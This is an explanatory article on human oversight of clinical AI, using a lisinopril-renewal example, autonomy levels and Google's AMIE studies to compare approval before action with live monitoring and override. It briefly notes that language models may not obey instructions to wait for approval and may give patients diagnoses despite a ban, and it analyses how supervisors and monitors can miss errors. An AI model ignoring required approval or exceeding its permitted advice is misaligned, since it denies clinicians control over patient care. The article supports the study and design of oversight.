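# Human approval before action and live monitoring with override: what each requires when AI is used in clinical care

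## What it means for a person to oversee a clinical AI system

Human oversight of clinical AI means watching software that takes part in patient care and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals and clinics use AI to read scans, draft notes, flag patients who may soon deteriorate and, in a few places, carry out treatment. How a person oversees such a system depends largely on whether they check its work before, while or after it acts. For a routine task such as renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets, a person could check at any of these points.

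Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for three years and is about to run out. Before renewing the prescription, someone should check that the patient's blood pressure is under control, the kidneys are working properly and blood potassium is normal, because lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels. An AI system with access to the medical record can make these checks and fill in the prescription.

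In one clinic, the prescription then goes into a doctor's queue and reaches the pharmacy only after the doctor has opened this patient's case and authorised the renewal. This is called *approval before action*. The doctor is the *reviewer*, the person who approves, edits or refuses what the system proposes.

Another clinic lets the system send prescription renewals by itself, while a pharmacist watches them go out and can cancel any of them. This is *live monitoring with override*, and the pharmacist is a *supervisor*. An *override* is any human act that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing or has recommended. To prevent harm, it has to happen within the *intervention window*, which runs from the first visible sign of a problem until nobody can prevent the harm any more. That window may be minutes for a drug running into a vein, while for a renewed prescription it may stay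 open until the patient collects the tablets, or some days longer.

A clinic can also let the renewals go out unwatched and have a doctor read all or a sample of them at the end of the month. This *later review* sometimes catches a slow-building harm before it is complete, but it mostly protects future patients, because a doctor who finds a run of bad renewals can get the system corrected.

Real arrangements mix these forms of oversight. A system that renews most prescriptions on its own may hand a case to a doctor because the potassium result is above a fixed limit or because the system's confidence is low. This handover is called an *escalation*, and it places that case under approval before action.

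Oversight also depends on what the system produces. It can give *advice* ("renewal looks appropriate") and leave the doctor to write the prescription, complete a *prepared order* that the doctor can approve with a click, or place an *executed order*, which is already at the pharmacy when anyone sees it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting orders for a clinician's approval and placing them autonomously as different levels of agency, and says a human check is most useful before any action that is irreversible or has serious consequences. Errors get through more easily at each step. Bad advice harms the patient only if the doctor acts on it, a bad prepared order can go through with one careless click, and a bad executed order goes through without anyone approving it.

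Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which particular people have the job of monitoring the system and intervening. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a doctor who signs every renewal and never prevents a harm provides little effective oversight. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from slower kinds in which developers track performance over many cases or compliance officers enforce rules. Approval and live monitoring are both forms of real-time oversight, while later review supplies much of the information used in the slower kinds.

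### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most writing on the subject uses two engineering phrases, "human in the loop" for approval before action and "human on the loop" for live monitoring. The loop is a control loop, the repeating cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. The cycle can't continue without approval from the person in the loop, while a person on the loop watches it as it runs.

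The distinction predates the terms for it. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely operated underwater robots, drew up a ten-level scale of automation, from a human doing everything to a machine doing everything. In a version for air traffic control on SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, the computer at level five carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.

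The term "on the loop" came into wider use through military drones. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions, because machines would come to react faster than people can. Moral Machines (2009), a blog on machine ethics, quoted the passage and expressed concern that the new wording reinforced an existing decline in the human role.

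Medicine adopted the vocabulary of human oversight but kept little of its precision. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) say the title phrase of their paper, *Clinician in the loop*, comes from engineering. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from AMIA, the American professional association for medical informatics, calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". A hospital that reports having a clinician in the loop may mean that a doctor authorises every order, or only that a doctor is nearby.

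### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a more exact vocabulary, a scale of five levels from A0 to A4. Two questions fix the level: whether the system has authority to execute the action, and whether a human must authorise each case. Applied to the lisinopril patient, the scale would look roughly like this:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
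|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the latest blood pressure and potassium readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewal at the same dose; the doctor writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription and releases it once a doctor authorises this case |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews by itself within limits the clinic has fixed, such as same drug, same dose, normal recent blood tests |
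| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Changes drugs and doses over months as new readings arrive |

Moving from A1 to A2 allows the system to prepare something executable. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary, because beyond it the system may act without anyone authorising each case at the time.

Approval before action ends at that step. If a doctor does nothing, the patient goes without a renewal at A2 but receives one at A3. Inattention therefore causes delay at A2 and lets the system's mistakes reach patients at A3. People at a clinic that adopts A3 still make a decision, but they make it weeks earlier, about a class of patients, and without seeing the individual patient's potassium result.

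Either or both of the other modes can apply once a system crosses the line. A clinic could have someone watch an A3 system live, review its work monthly, or do both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which addresses the same problem in software security, includes both in its version of the level. A person decides in advance which reversible actions with limited consequences the system may take, can halt it in real time, and audits a sample of its actions afterwards.

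An approval button does not by itself make a workflow A2. Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who clicks through a hundred renewals without reading them has authorised each one explicitly, but has not met the other two requirements, and the patients are no safer than under A3. The classification also has to take into account how the reviewer uses the button, which is much harder to establish from a product description than whether the button exists.

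Other classifications put the critical line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* locates it at the move from advisory support to delegated execution. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah's draft law on clinical AI sorts systems by whether a clinician reviews before the system acts. The middle level in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), however, blurs the two roles by giving the clinician both a review before clinical action and a power of override. The agreement is also only among people proposing schemes. Liu and Liu present theirs as a viewpoint and say that independent evaluators still have to test whether different users would assign the same level to the same case.

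The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. The same software might summarise the lisinopril patient's record (A0), prepare the renewal (A2) and send a reminder about an overdue blood test without anyone's approval (A3). Another clinic might let that software send the renewals too. The level can also vary by patient within one task. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI tool act autonomously for a defined subset of cases and only support the clinician in the rest.

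Setting matters because the harm an error causes depends on whether anyone can still correct it. A professor of medicine whom Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* said that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where follow-up allows correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for coordinating care, ties each grant of autonomy to a type of task, a version of the care pathway and a hospital unit, and automatically downgrades it when monitoring measures breach their thresholds. A vendor who advertises a product only as "level 3" omits these details, which are most of what a hospital would need to know.

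### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

The mode of oversight determines when a person can act, but not whether they are in a position to act well. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued that a clinician's involvement is not enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Comment* on the article lists their four conditions. The clinician must know how the system works, have enough time to assess what it produces, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to step in in practice.

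A reviewer needs to understand the AI system as well as the medicine. A doctor reviewing lisinopril renewals may know the drug well but not know that the system reads only the clinic's own laboratory results, and so misses last week's hospital blood test. The reviewer also needs enough time. Someone with two hundred renewals to review in an hour has eighteen seconds for each, which is too little to open the record.

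Authority is harder to judge from outside, because a clinician can have it formally and still find it difficult to use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor is allowed to overrule the tool, but must then document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the doctor faces liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. Agreeing with the tool is easier, but it could lead to unnecessary and harmful care.

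The practical ability to intervene is the condition of oversight that people are most likely to overlook until they need it. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous renewal may have the knowledge, time and authority to stop it, but will fail if the cancel command does not reach the pharmacy's computer before the tablets go out. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do so.

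Both modes need all four conditions, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Extra time, for example, does not help a reviewer who cannot tell what the system missed. The two modes tend to lack different conditions, because a reviewer can hold an order back while thinking, whereas a supervisor has to notice a problem, decide and act within the intervention window.

Other authors list similar conditions. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, restates them as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to continue care safely when the system is unavailable. A supervisor who cannot treat the patient without the system will hesitate to switch it off. According to *Beyond Automation*, a process can formally have a human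 in the loop and remain "substantively machine-led" if that person lacks time, authority and information. These are reasoned proposals from people who know clinical work, and they describe conditions that make good oversight possible but do not guarantee it.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Even with all four conditions in place, a reviewer can still approve a bad order. The main reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence or the clinician's own judgment contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to that law for healthcare facilities, distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their first impression and dismiss it when it does not.

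Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following a wrong output, as when the system proposes renewing lisinopril and the doctor approves even though the potassium result on the same screen is far too high. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system raised no warning. For example, another clinic has just started the patient on a second drug that raises potassium, the system does not flag it, and the doctor, who would once have checked the medication list by habit, does not look. Errors of omission are harder to spot afterwards because the record contains no bad recommendation.

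The opposite mistake is a *false override*, in which a person rejects or alters a correct output. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore replace one kind of harm with another. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, describes the clinician as the "final filter" on AI output and cautions that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. Experiments have measured how far they fall short.

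### How much autonomy clinical AI has in 2026

Most clinical AI still works at A0 to A2. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers, clinicians and others in the United States between August and December 2025. They found that systems sold as "agentic", meaning able to pursue a goal through several steps on their own, mostly served as assistants under firm human control. One interviewee called current systems "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, though the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The interviewees saw the most success in documentation and administrative work such as billing and scheduling, where a mistake is less likely to injure someone directly.

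Twenty interviews, some with people referred by other interviewees, cannot show how common each level is, but the findings fit other accounts. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments of agentic clinical AI as substantially human-supervised. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* finds no medical agent that fully reaches its top level, at which the system runs a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

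But some clinical systems act without case-by-case approval, so Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' further conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is too strong if it rules such systems out. Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions in a pilot. Automated insulin pumps, whether or not their control software counts as AI, have for years measured patients' glucose and adjusted the dose without anyone approving each change. These pumps are *closed-loop devices*, which measure a patient's state and alter treatment by themselves, and the person overseeing one is often the patient.

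## Approval before action: how it works and what it requires

Utah is piloting a system, made by a company called Doctronic, that helps patients renew existing prescriptions. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request, so for now the pilot runs under approval before action. Even so, the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended in April that the state suspend the pilot pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires a clinical reassessment. Whether a practitioner's signature counts as a reassessment depends on what happens between the system's proposal and the signature.

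### Preparing the action and holding it

For the lisinopril patient, the system first reads the record and fills in the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy. It should also attach the evidence it used, such as the latest potassium result and the date of the test.

Other software can check the draft before a person sees it. In the framework described in *ClinGuard*, a separate rule-based program puts each proposal through five checks:

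1. Does the system have permission to take this action and use this patient's data?
2. Does every claim point to a source?
3. Does hospital policy allow the action?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and who must therefore sign?

When a proposal fails a rule, the program sends it back for revision, blocks it or hands it to a person. This saves the reviewer from having to catch clerical errors, but a prescription can pass every rule and still be wrong for the patient. ClinGuard's developers have tested it only on stored hospital records and don't yet claim that it improves safety or reduces workload.

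The action must then wait for approval, and the system must be unable to release it. ClinGuard keeps high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, and limits the connections it uses to the permissions each action needs. Telling a language model to wait for approval is a much weaker safeguard, because models do not always follow instructions.

A doctor's signature should also apply to only one version of the order. When ClinGuard's checking program authorises an action, it signs a digital fingerprint of that exact action, so any later change can be detected. A clinic could treat a doctor's approval the same way. If the system changes the dose after the doctor has signed, the order should go back to the doctor.

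### What the reviewer needs to see

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes an AI-drafted chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidney function is declining. The dose looks plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's own protocol, a recent dose adjustment or the trend in the patient's laboratory values. A doctor who sees only the draft and the system's summary may be unable to tell, because a summary that omits a recent dose adjustment looks the same as one for a patient who never had an adjustment.

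The reviewer therefore needs the source record as well as the summary, and a quick way to find the relevant part of the record. ClinGuard links each claim to its source and shows the time of the entry, the uncertainty and any conflicting evidence. With such a link, a doctor can check a potassium result in seconds instead of searching the whole record.

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, analysed 64 Reddit threads from nursing, medical and health informatics communities. People who discussed AI-written documentation said drafting was faster, but they still had to check the text against its sources and correct it. A few described reconstructing clinical reasoning that the draft had left out. These accounts come mainly from four threads, so they illustrate the kind of work that remains but don't measure how much.

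Sometimes the record does not contain what the reviewer needs. In the threads about sending newborns home from hospital, contributors said the decision depended on the records, but also on what colleagues knew, what nurses had observed at the bedside and how well the family was coping. To verify an AI-written discharge summary, a doctor might have to phone a nurse or talk to the parents.

Atiku and colleagues use the term *oversight asymmetry* for when someone has the duty to check an output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. They assess one reviewer and one checking task at a time. The same doctor may be well placed to check a lisinopril renewal but not a newborn's discharge summary.

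### A real choice and a record of it

The reviewer can approve the proposal, edit it, refuse it or decide to see the patient first. Even a routine prescription renewal may need more than a yes or no. At the *Newsweek* health summit that Tanner covered, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that renewals are relatively low-risk, but that a worrying laboratory value might warrant changing the medication.

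Doctors also need a workable way to refuse a renewal. Suppose the lisinopril patient has five tablets left and the clinic has no free appointment for six weeks. A doctor who would rather see the patient first must either approve a renewal they are not satisfied with or interrupt treatment, and will probably approve it. If the clinic wants its reviewers to make real decisions, it has to keep some appointments or telephone slots free for patients whose renewals are held back. The software should also make refusing a renewal as quick as approving one.

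The last step is to record the decision. The record needs more than a name and a time, which show only that somebody signed. Research offers little guidance on what else to keep. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports and found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

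ClinGuard keeps a fuller decision record, which contains the evidence used, the policies that applied, the alternatives considered, the chain of confirmations and a fingerprint of the patient data from before the system made its proposal. An investigator could use it to tell whether a doctor overlooked a high potassium result or signed before the laboratory had reported it. The clinic would retrain the doctor in the first case and look at the timing of its blood tests in the second.

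### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be ill, busy or unaware that a case is waiting, so the clinic needs a rule for proposals that nobody answers. If the rule lets the order go ahead after a set time, the clinic has replaced approval with a veto. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under Utah's draft law on clinical AI, an arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it does not count as meaningful review.

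An order that stays on hold indefinitely can also harm the patient, who may run out of tablets while waiting. The safer rule is to pass the case to another reviewer when the deadline expires. ClinGuard requires every care pathway to have a named owner and an escalation route, and it escalates delayed cases.

The deadline for approval should depend on how soon waiting becomes dangerous. A lisinopril renewal can wait a few days if the patient still has tablets, but treatment for a dangerously high potassium level cannot. Whether a clinic can meet its deadlines depends on how many requests are waiting and how many reviewers are on duty.

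### The guardrailed AMIE study

Google researchers have tested the whole sequence in simulated consultations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Their version, guardrailed AMIE, is not allowed to give individual medical advice, which covers any diagnosis specific to the patient and any recommendation of treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle changes.

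The system first takes a history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions to narrow the list. At the end it summarises what the patient said and invites corrections. Patients often press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one, so a second AI agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains advice, the agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts.

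After the interview, AMIE writes a standard clinical note in four parts: what the patient reports, any measurements or test results, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps. The patient receives that message only after a primary care physician authorises it.

The physician works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript of the interview beside the note and the draft message. The physician can edit any part of the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

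The review can happen at any time after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues chose this arrangement, which they call asynchronous oversight, because a service with live supervision is limited by the number of clinicians available. Their example is Mo, a chat agent on the telehealth platform Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. A study of AMIE in a real clinic used live supervisors rather than asynchronous oversight.

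For the experiment, an examination laboratory wrote 60 scenarios with known correct answers. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to diagnose or manage independently, and half did not. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group had 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same ban on giving advice and wrote their own notes and messages.

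Twenty primary care physicians with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then acted as reviewers. They did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to behave as if they were responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 other physicians rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| Share of the 60 scenarios | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
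|---|---|---|---|
| Interview rated free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

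AMIE mostly kept to the ban on individual advice. Raters found definite advice in none of its replies, but in 15% of the scenarios handled by early-career physicians and 5% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. However, only one rater judged each conversation, and what counts as individual advice is debatable. Three raters who had labelled earlier AMIE conversations for individual advice agreed 80% of the time.

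Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the control groups', probably because its notes were longer. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described editing as mentally demanding, often because they had to adapt one note for the patient, other clinicians and billing.

The reviewers accepted 56 of AMIE's 60 messages (93.3%), but independent raters thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half of AMIE's cases. In 43.3% of cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

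The reviewers' edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of AMIE's 60 scenarios (6.7%), left it unchanged in 43 and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). Edits to the control groups' notes improved it more often, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

This suggests that a doctor's review does not always improve an AI's work, but review could still be useful, since the result has several possible explanations. AMIE's diagnoses started out better, which left less room for improvement and more for decline. Some edits only shortened the text, for instance by removing AMIE's reasons for its list of diagnoses. The reviewers had no special training, and they and the raters may have imagined different clinical settings.

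Reviewers also made changes that a diagnostic score does not capture. They often added an urgent referral or a missing test. AMIE's notes sometimes contained factual errors. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The researchers read through the edits and found that reviewers consistently corrected such errors. Edits also improved the follow-up recommendations but tended to worsen AMIE's choice of investigations.

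Reviewers could either send a message or request a follow-up. In interviews, some said these options were too limited and asked for ways to phone the patient, schedule tests or call an ambulance. They might have accepted fewer messages with those options, so the 93.3% acceptance rate reflects the interface as well as the quality of the drafts.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a clinic. Actors worked from prepared cases and communicated only by text, so nobody could examine a patient, and a bad decision harmed no one. The clinicians in the control groups had no training in the way they were asked to work, which was unfamiliar and conflicts with how doctors in particular learn to take a history. As Vedadi and colleagues note, the control groups' results do not show that AMIE is better than clinicians doing their normal jobs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the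 study.

The time saving is even less certain, because the consultations used for comparison came from an earlier experiment, where different physicians on different cases may have worked at a different pace. The comparison also covers only the review, and a doctor would still have to see the patients whose messages the reviewers declined to send. A clinic would need to measure both arrangements with its own patients to know how much time it would save.

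### What counts as approving a case

Clinics collect signatures in several ways that look like approval before action, but not all of them qualify. One test is Liu and Liu's requirement that authorisation be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Another is the requirement in Utah's draft, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that a licensed provider evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient and have the authority to change or reject it.

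If a doctor looks at each patient's results, then selects forty renewals and clicks "approve all", all forty approvals are case-specific. If the doctor opens only five cases and trusts the rest because those five looked fine, only five patients have had an approval. Under Utah's draft, checking a sample of outputs does not count as meaningful review, and neither does review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. An outside observer can't tell these two doctors apart unless the software records which cases each of them opened and for how long.

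A doctor signs a standing order before the case exists, so it is not case-specific authorisation. For example, a clinic's medical director might write that the system may renew lisinopril for any adult whose blood pressure and potassium were within set limits in the past six months. The director may have thought harder about this rule than most doctors think about a single renewal, but nobody has judged whether renewal suits the individual patient.

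Such an order can still be a sensible way to run a service. It places the system at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, and they propose that a clinic record the system's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice." Utah's draft also has separate classes for systems that act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action and systems that wait for a provider's decision.

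Some plans are harder to classify because a doctor approves them once for a named patient and the system then carries them out over several months. Suppose the doctor approves three monthly supplies of lisinopril at the same dose. The doctor has judged each supply for this patient and the system has nothing left to decide, so the approval reasonably covers all three as long as the facts behind it still hold. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail in the second month, those facts have changed, and the plan should stop until the doctor has reviewed it.

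Suppose the plan allows the system to raise the dose every four weeks until the blood pressure reaches a target. The doctor has approved the goal and the first dose, but the system will choose the later doses based on readings that have not been taken yet. Those later doses are delegated actions, even though the doctor knows the patient and has signed the plan.

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* addresses this problem for AI systems that manage care over long periods. A single authorisation at the start may not be enough, because the scope, consequences and conditions of the system's actions can change. The paper recommends renewing authorisation when something material changes, without repeated formal consent for routine adjustments. Both clinician and patient have a say in renewal. The doctor decides whether continued delegation is still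 clinically justified, and the patient decides whether it is still acceptable. For the lisinopril plan, a clinic could require new approval after an abnormal blood test, a new drug or a hospital stay, and let the patient withdraw at any time.

A doctor who signs a single renewal without opening the record gives explicit approval for one patient, but that approval is inadequate if the doctor did not have the information to judge the prescription. Under Utah's draft, a clinician who confirms only that a form is complete has not carried out a meaningful review.

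However, a reviewer does not have to open the full record every time. If the approval screen shows the actual potassium result, its date, the recent blood pressure readings and the current medication list, all taken directly from the record, the doctor may have everything needed for a routine renewal. A statement from the system that the blood tests are normal is not an adequate substitute, because the doctor would be relying on the system to check itself.

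## Live monitoring with override: how it works and what it requires

Under approval before action, a prescription waits until the reviewer decides on it. Live monitoring removes the wait, so the patient's safety depends on how fast the supervisor can catch a mistake and on what happens to the patient afterwards.

### From the action to a safe state

Suppose the system renews lisinopril for a patient whose latest potassium result is far too high. The supervising pharmacist can notice the problem only if the screen shows the potassium result along with the patient's name and the drug, and only if the pharmacist is looking at it. The pharmacist then judges whether the result is real, because a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high reading. If the result is real, the pharmacist cancels the prescription before the patient collects the tablets.

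That prevents one harm but leaves the patient with a dangerous potassium level and, soon, no blood pressure treatment. Someone still has to phone the patient, arrange an urgent blood test and choose another drug. The override is complete only when the patient is in a *safe state*, meaning one they can stay in without harm until ordinary care resumes.

Gaube and colleagues describe the supervisor's part of this sequence as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor collects cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. Monitoring fails if the cues are missing or late, or if the supervisor overlooks or misreads them. To intervene, the supervisor needs to be willing to act as well as have the authority and means, and may hesitate when a stop has significant drawbacks and may prove unnecessary.

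### The timing condition

All of this takes time, and it has to fit into the intervention window:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the correction to take effect < intervention window*

The window for intervening opens at the first visible sign of trouble, which may come well after the mistake. If a wrong dose causes lasting harm after an hour but nothing shows on the monitor for the first fifty minutes, the supervisor has only ten minutes to act. A slow sensor therefore shortens the window, however attentive the supervisor is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) that device makers account for sensor delay. If a device relies on a person to take over after a fault, FDA also asks makers to consider that person's reaction time, training and access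 to the controls.

There is usually plenty of time to correct a wrong statement in a chat before it causes harm. If a chat assistant recommended a potassium-based salt substitute to the lisinopril patient, the combination could push potassium too high, but the patient would first have to buy the substitute and use it for a while. A supervisor could let the chat finish and then correct the advice.

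A wrong bolus, a dose that goes into a vein all at once, is much harder to correct. If an automated pump gives far too much propofol, an anaesthetic, to a sedated patient who is breathing unaided, the patient may stop breathing, and the monitor will show it. Stopping the pump doesn't remove the drug already in the blood, so someone has to breathe for the patient with a mask until the drug wears off.

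The times below are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Wrong advice in a chat | Wrong bolus, supervisor at the bedside | Wrong bolus, supervisor in a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 min | 45 s | 45 s |
| Decide | 1 min | 15 s | 15 s |
| Act | 15 min | 30 s | 3 min |
| Correction takes effect | 2 min | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 20 min | 2 min | 4 min 30 s |
| Intervention window | 1 day | 4 min | 4 min |

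The supervisor in the control room is as alert as the one at the bedside but still arrives too late. A better alarm that cut the time to notice to ten seconds would bring the total down to 3 minutes 55 seconds, leaving five seconds to spare. A colleague beside the patient who can start ventilation would help more. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* lists the possibility of one anaesthetist supervising several operations from a control room as a benefit of automated anaesthesia.

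The condition also has to hold when the supervisor is slower than usual. A supervisor who usually notices a problem within 45 seconds but sometimes takes three minutes will fail some patients, even though the average time looks fine.

### The AMIE clinic study

Google's AMIE has also worked with real patients under live supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 adults at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient had an urgent care appointment within the next five days for a single complaint. Clinic staff had judged that none needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

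AMIE took a history and then told the patient about possible diagnoses. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps as topics to discuss with the clinician. Unlike in the guardrailed AMIE study, the patient received all of this without a physician's authorisation.

Seven physicians, all board-certified in internal medicine, took turns as supervisors. A supervisor followed one conversation at a time through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Once the chat began, the supervisor's camera and microphone were off, though the patient knew that a physician was watching. The researchers trained the supervisors to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

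1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
3. The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to stop.

Of the four situations, the third relies most on medical judgment, and supervisors had a milder option than stopping the chat. When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns and correct any errors. If a mistake could wait a few minutes, the supervisor could therefore let AMIE finish. The patient also had a later appointment with a different clinician, who was meant to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. This second check was less dependable, because in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported having no chance to read either document before the visit.

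The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to review all the data, including the transcripts, and check that the supervision was working. They made no changes and resumed recruitment.

No supervisor stopped a conversation. On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient during or after the chat. One asked about symptoms to check for an emergency, and there was none. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

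Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews afterwards. They said they mainly observed once the conversation was under way, and they thought AMIE was thorough and generally in line with their own reading of the case. They spent much of their effort getting patients connected, and microphone and screen-sharing permissions were a recurring problem. They worried about how AMIE would handle urgent cases and that it might reinforce health anxiety.

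Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE is feasible and conversationally safe for this task. Having no stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could be above zero. If 3% of such conversations led to a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a service that held 10,000 such conversations a year would have 300 stops.

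Even that calculation treats the 100 conversations as tests of one system, but the researchers changed AMIE's underlying model halfway through, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because replies had become too slow. For either model alone, about fifty conversations without a stop are consistent with a rate of up to about 6%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the supervising physicians would recognise a dangerous conversation. Zero stops could mean that no conversation was dangerous or that the physicians missed the danger. If they would catch only half of all dangerous conversations, a 3% ceiling on stops becomes a 6% ceiling on dangerous conversations. The study did not test their ability to catch a serious error. Researchers could measure it by having actors hold conversations in which the system makes planted mistakes, without telling the supervisors which conversations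 contain them.

Other evidence from the study is somewhat reassuring. Three physicians who had not supervised the conversation rated each transcript, and they mostly rated AMIE's conversations favourably. However, they were scoring the quality of the consultation, not looking for moments when the supervisor should have stepped in. In the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to read AMIE's output, one rated the preparation as somewhat harmful and none as very harmful.

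Some mistakes would be almost impossible to catch live. Eight weeks after the visits, physicians reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended and found that AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 cases. The supervisor could hardly have known what was missing from the other ten lists, because in some cases nobody could settle the diagnosis without further tests. An incomplete list was not necessarily harmful, since each patient was about to see a clinician.

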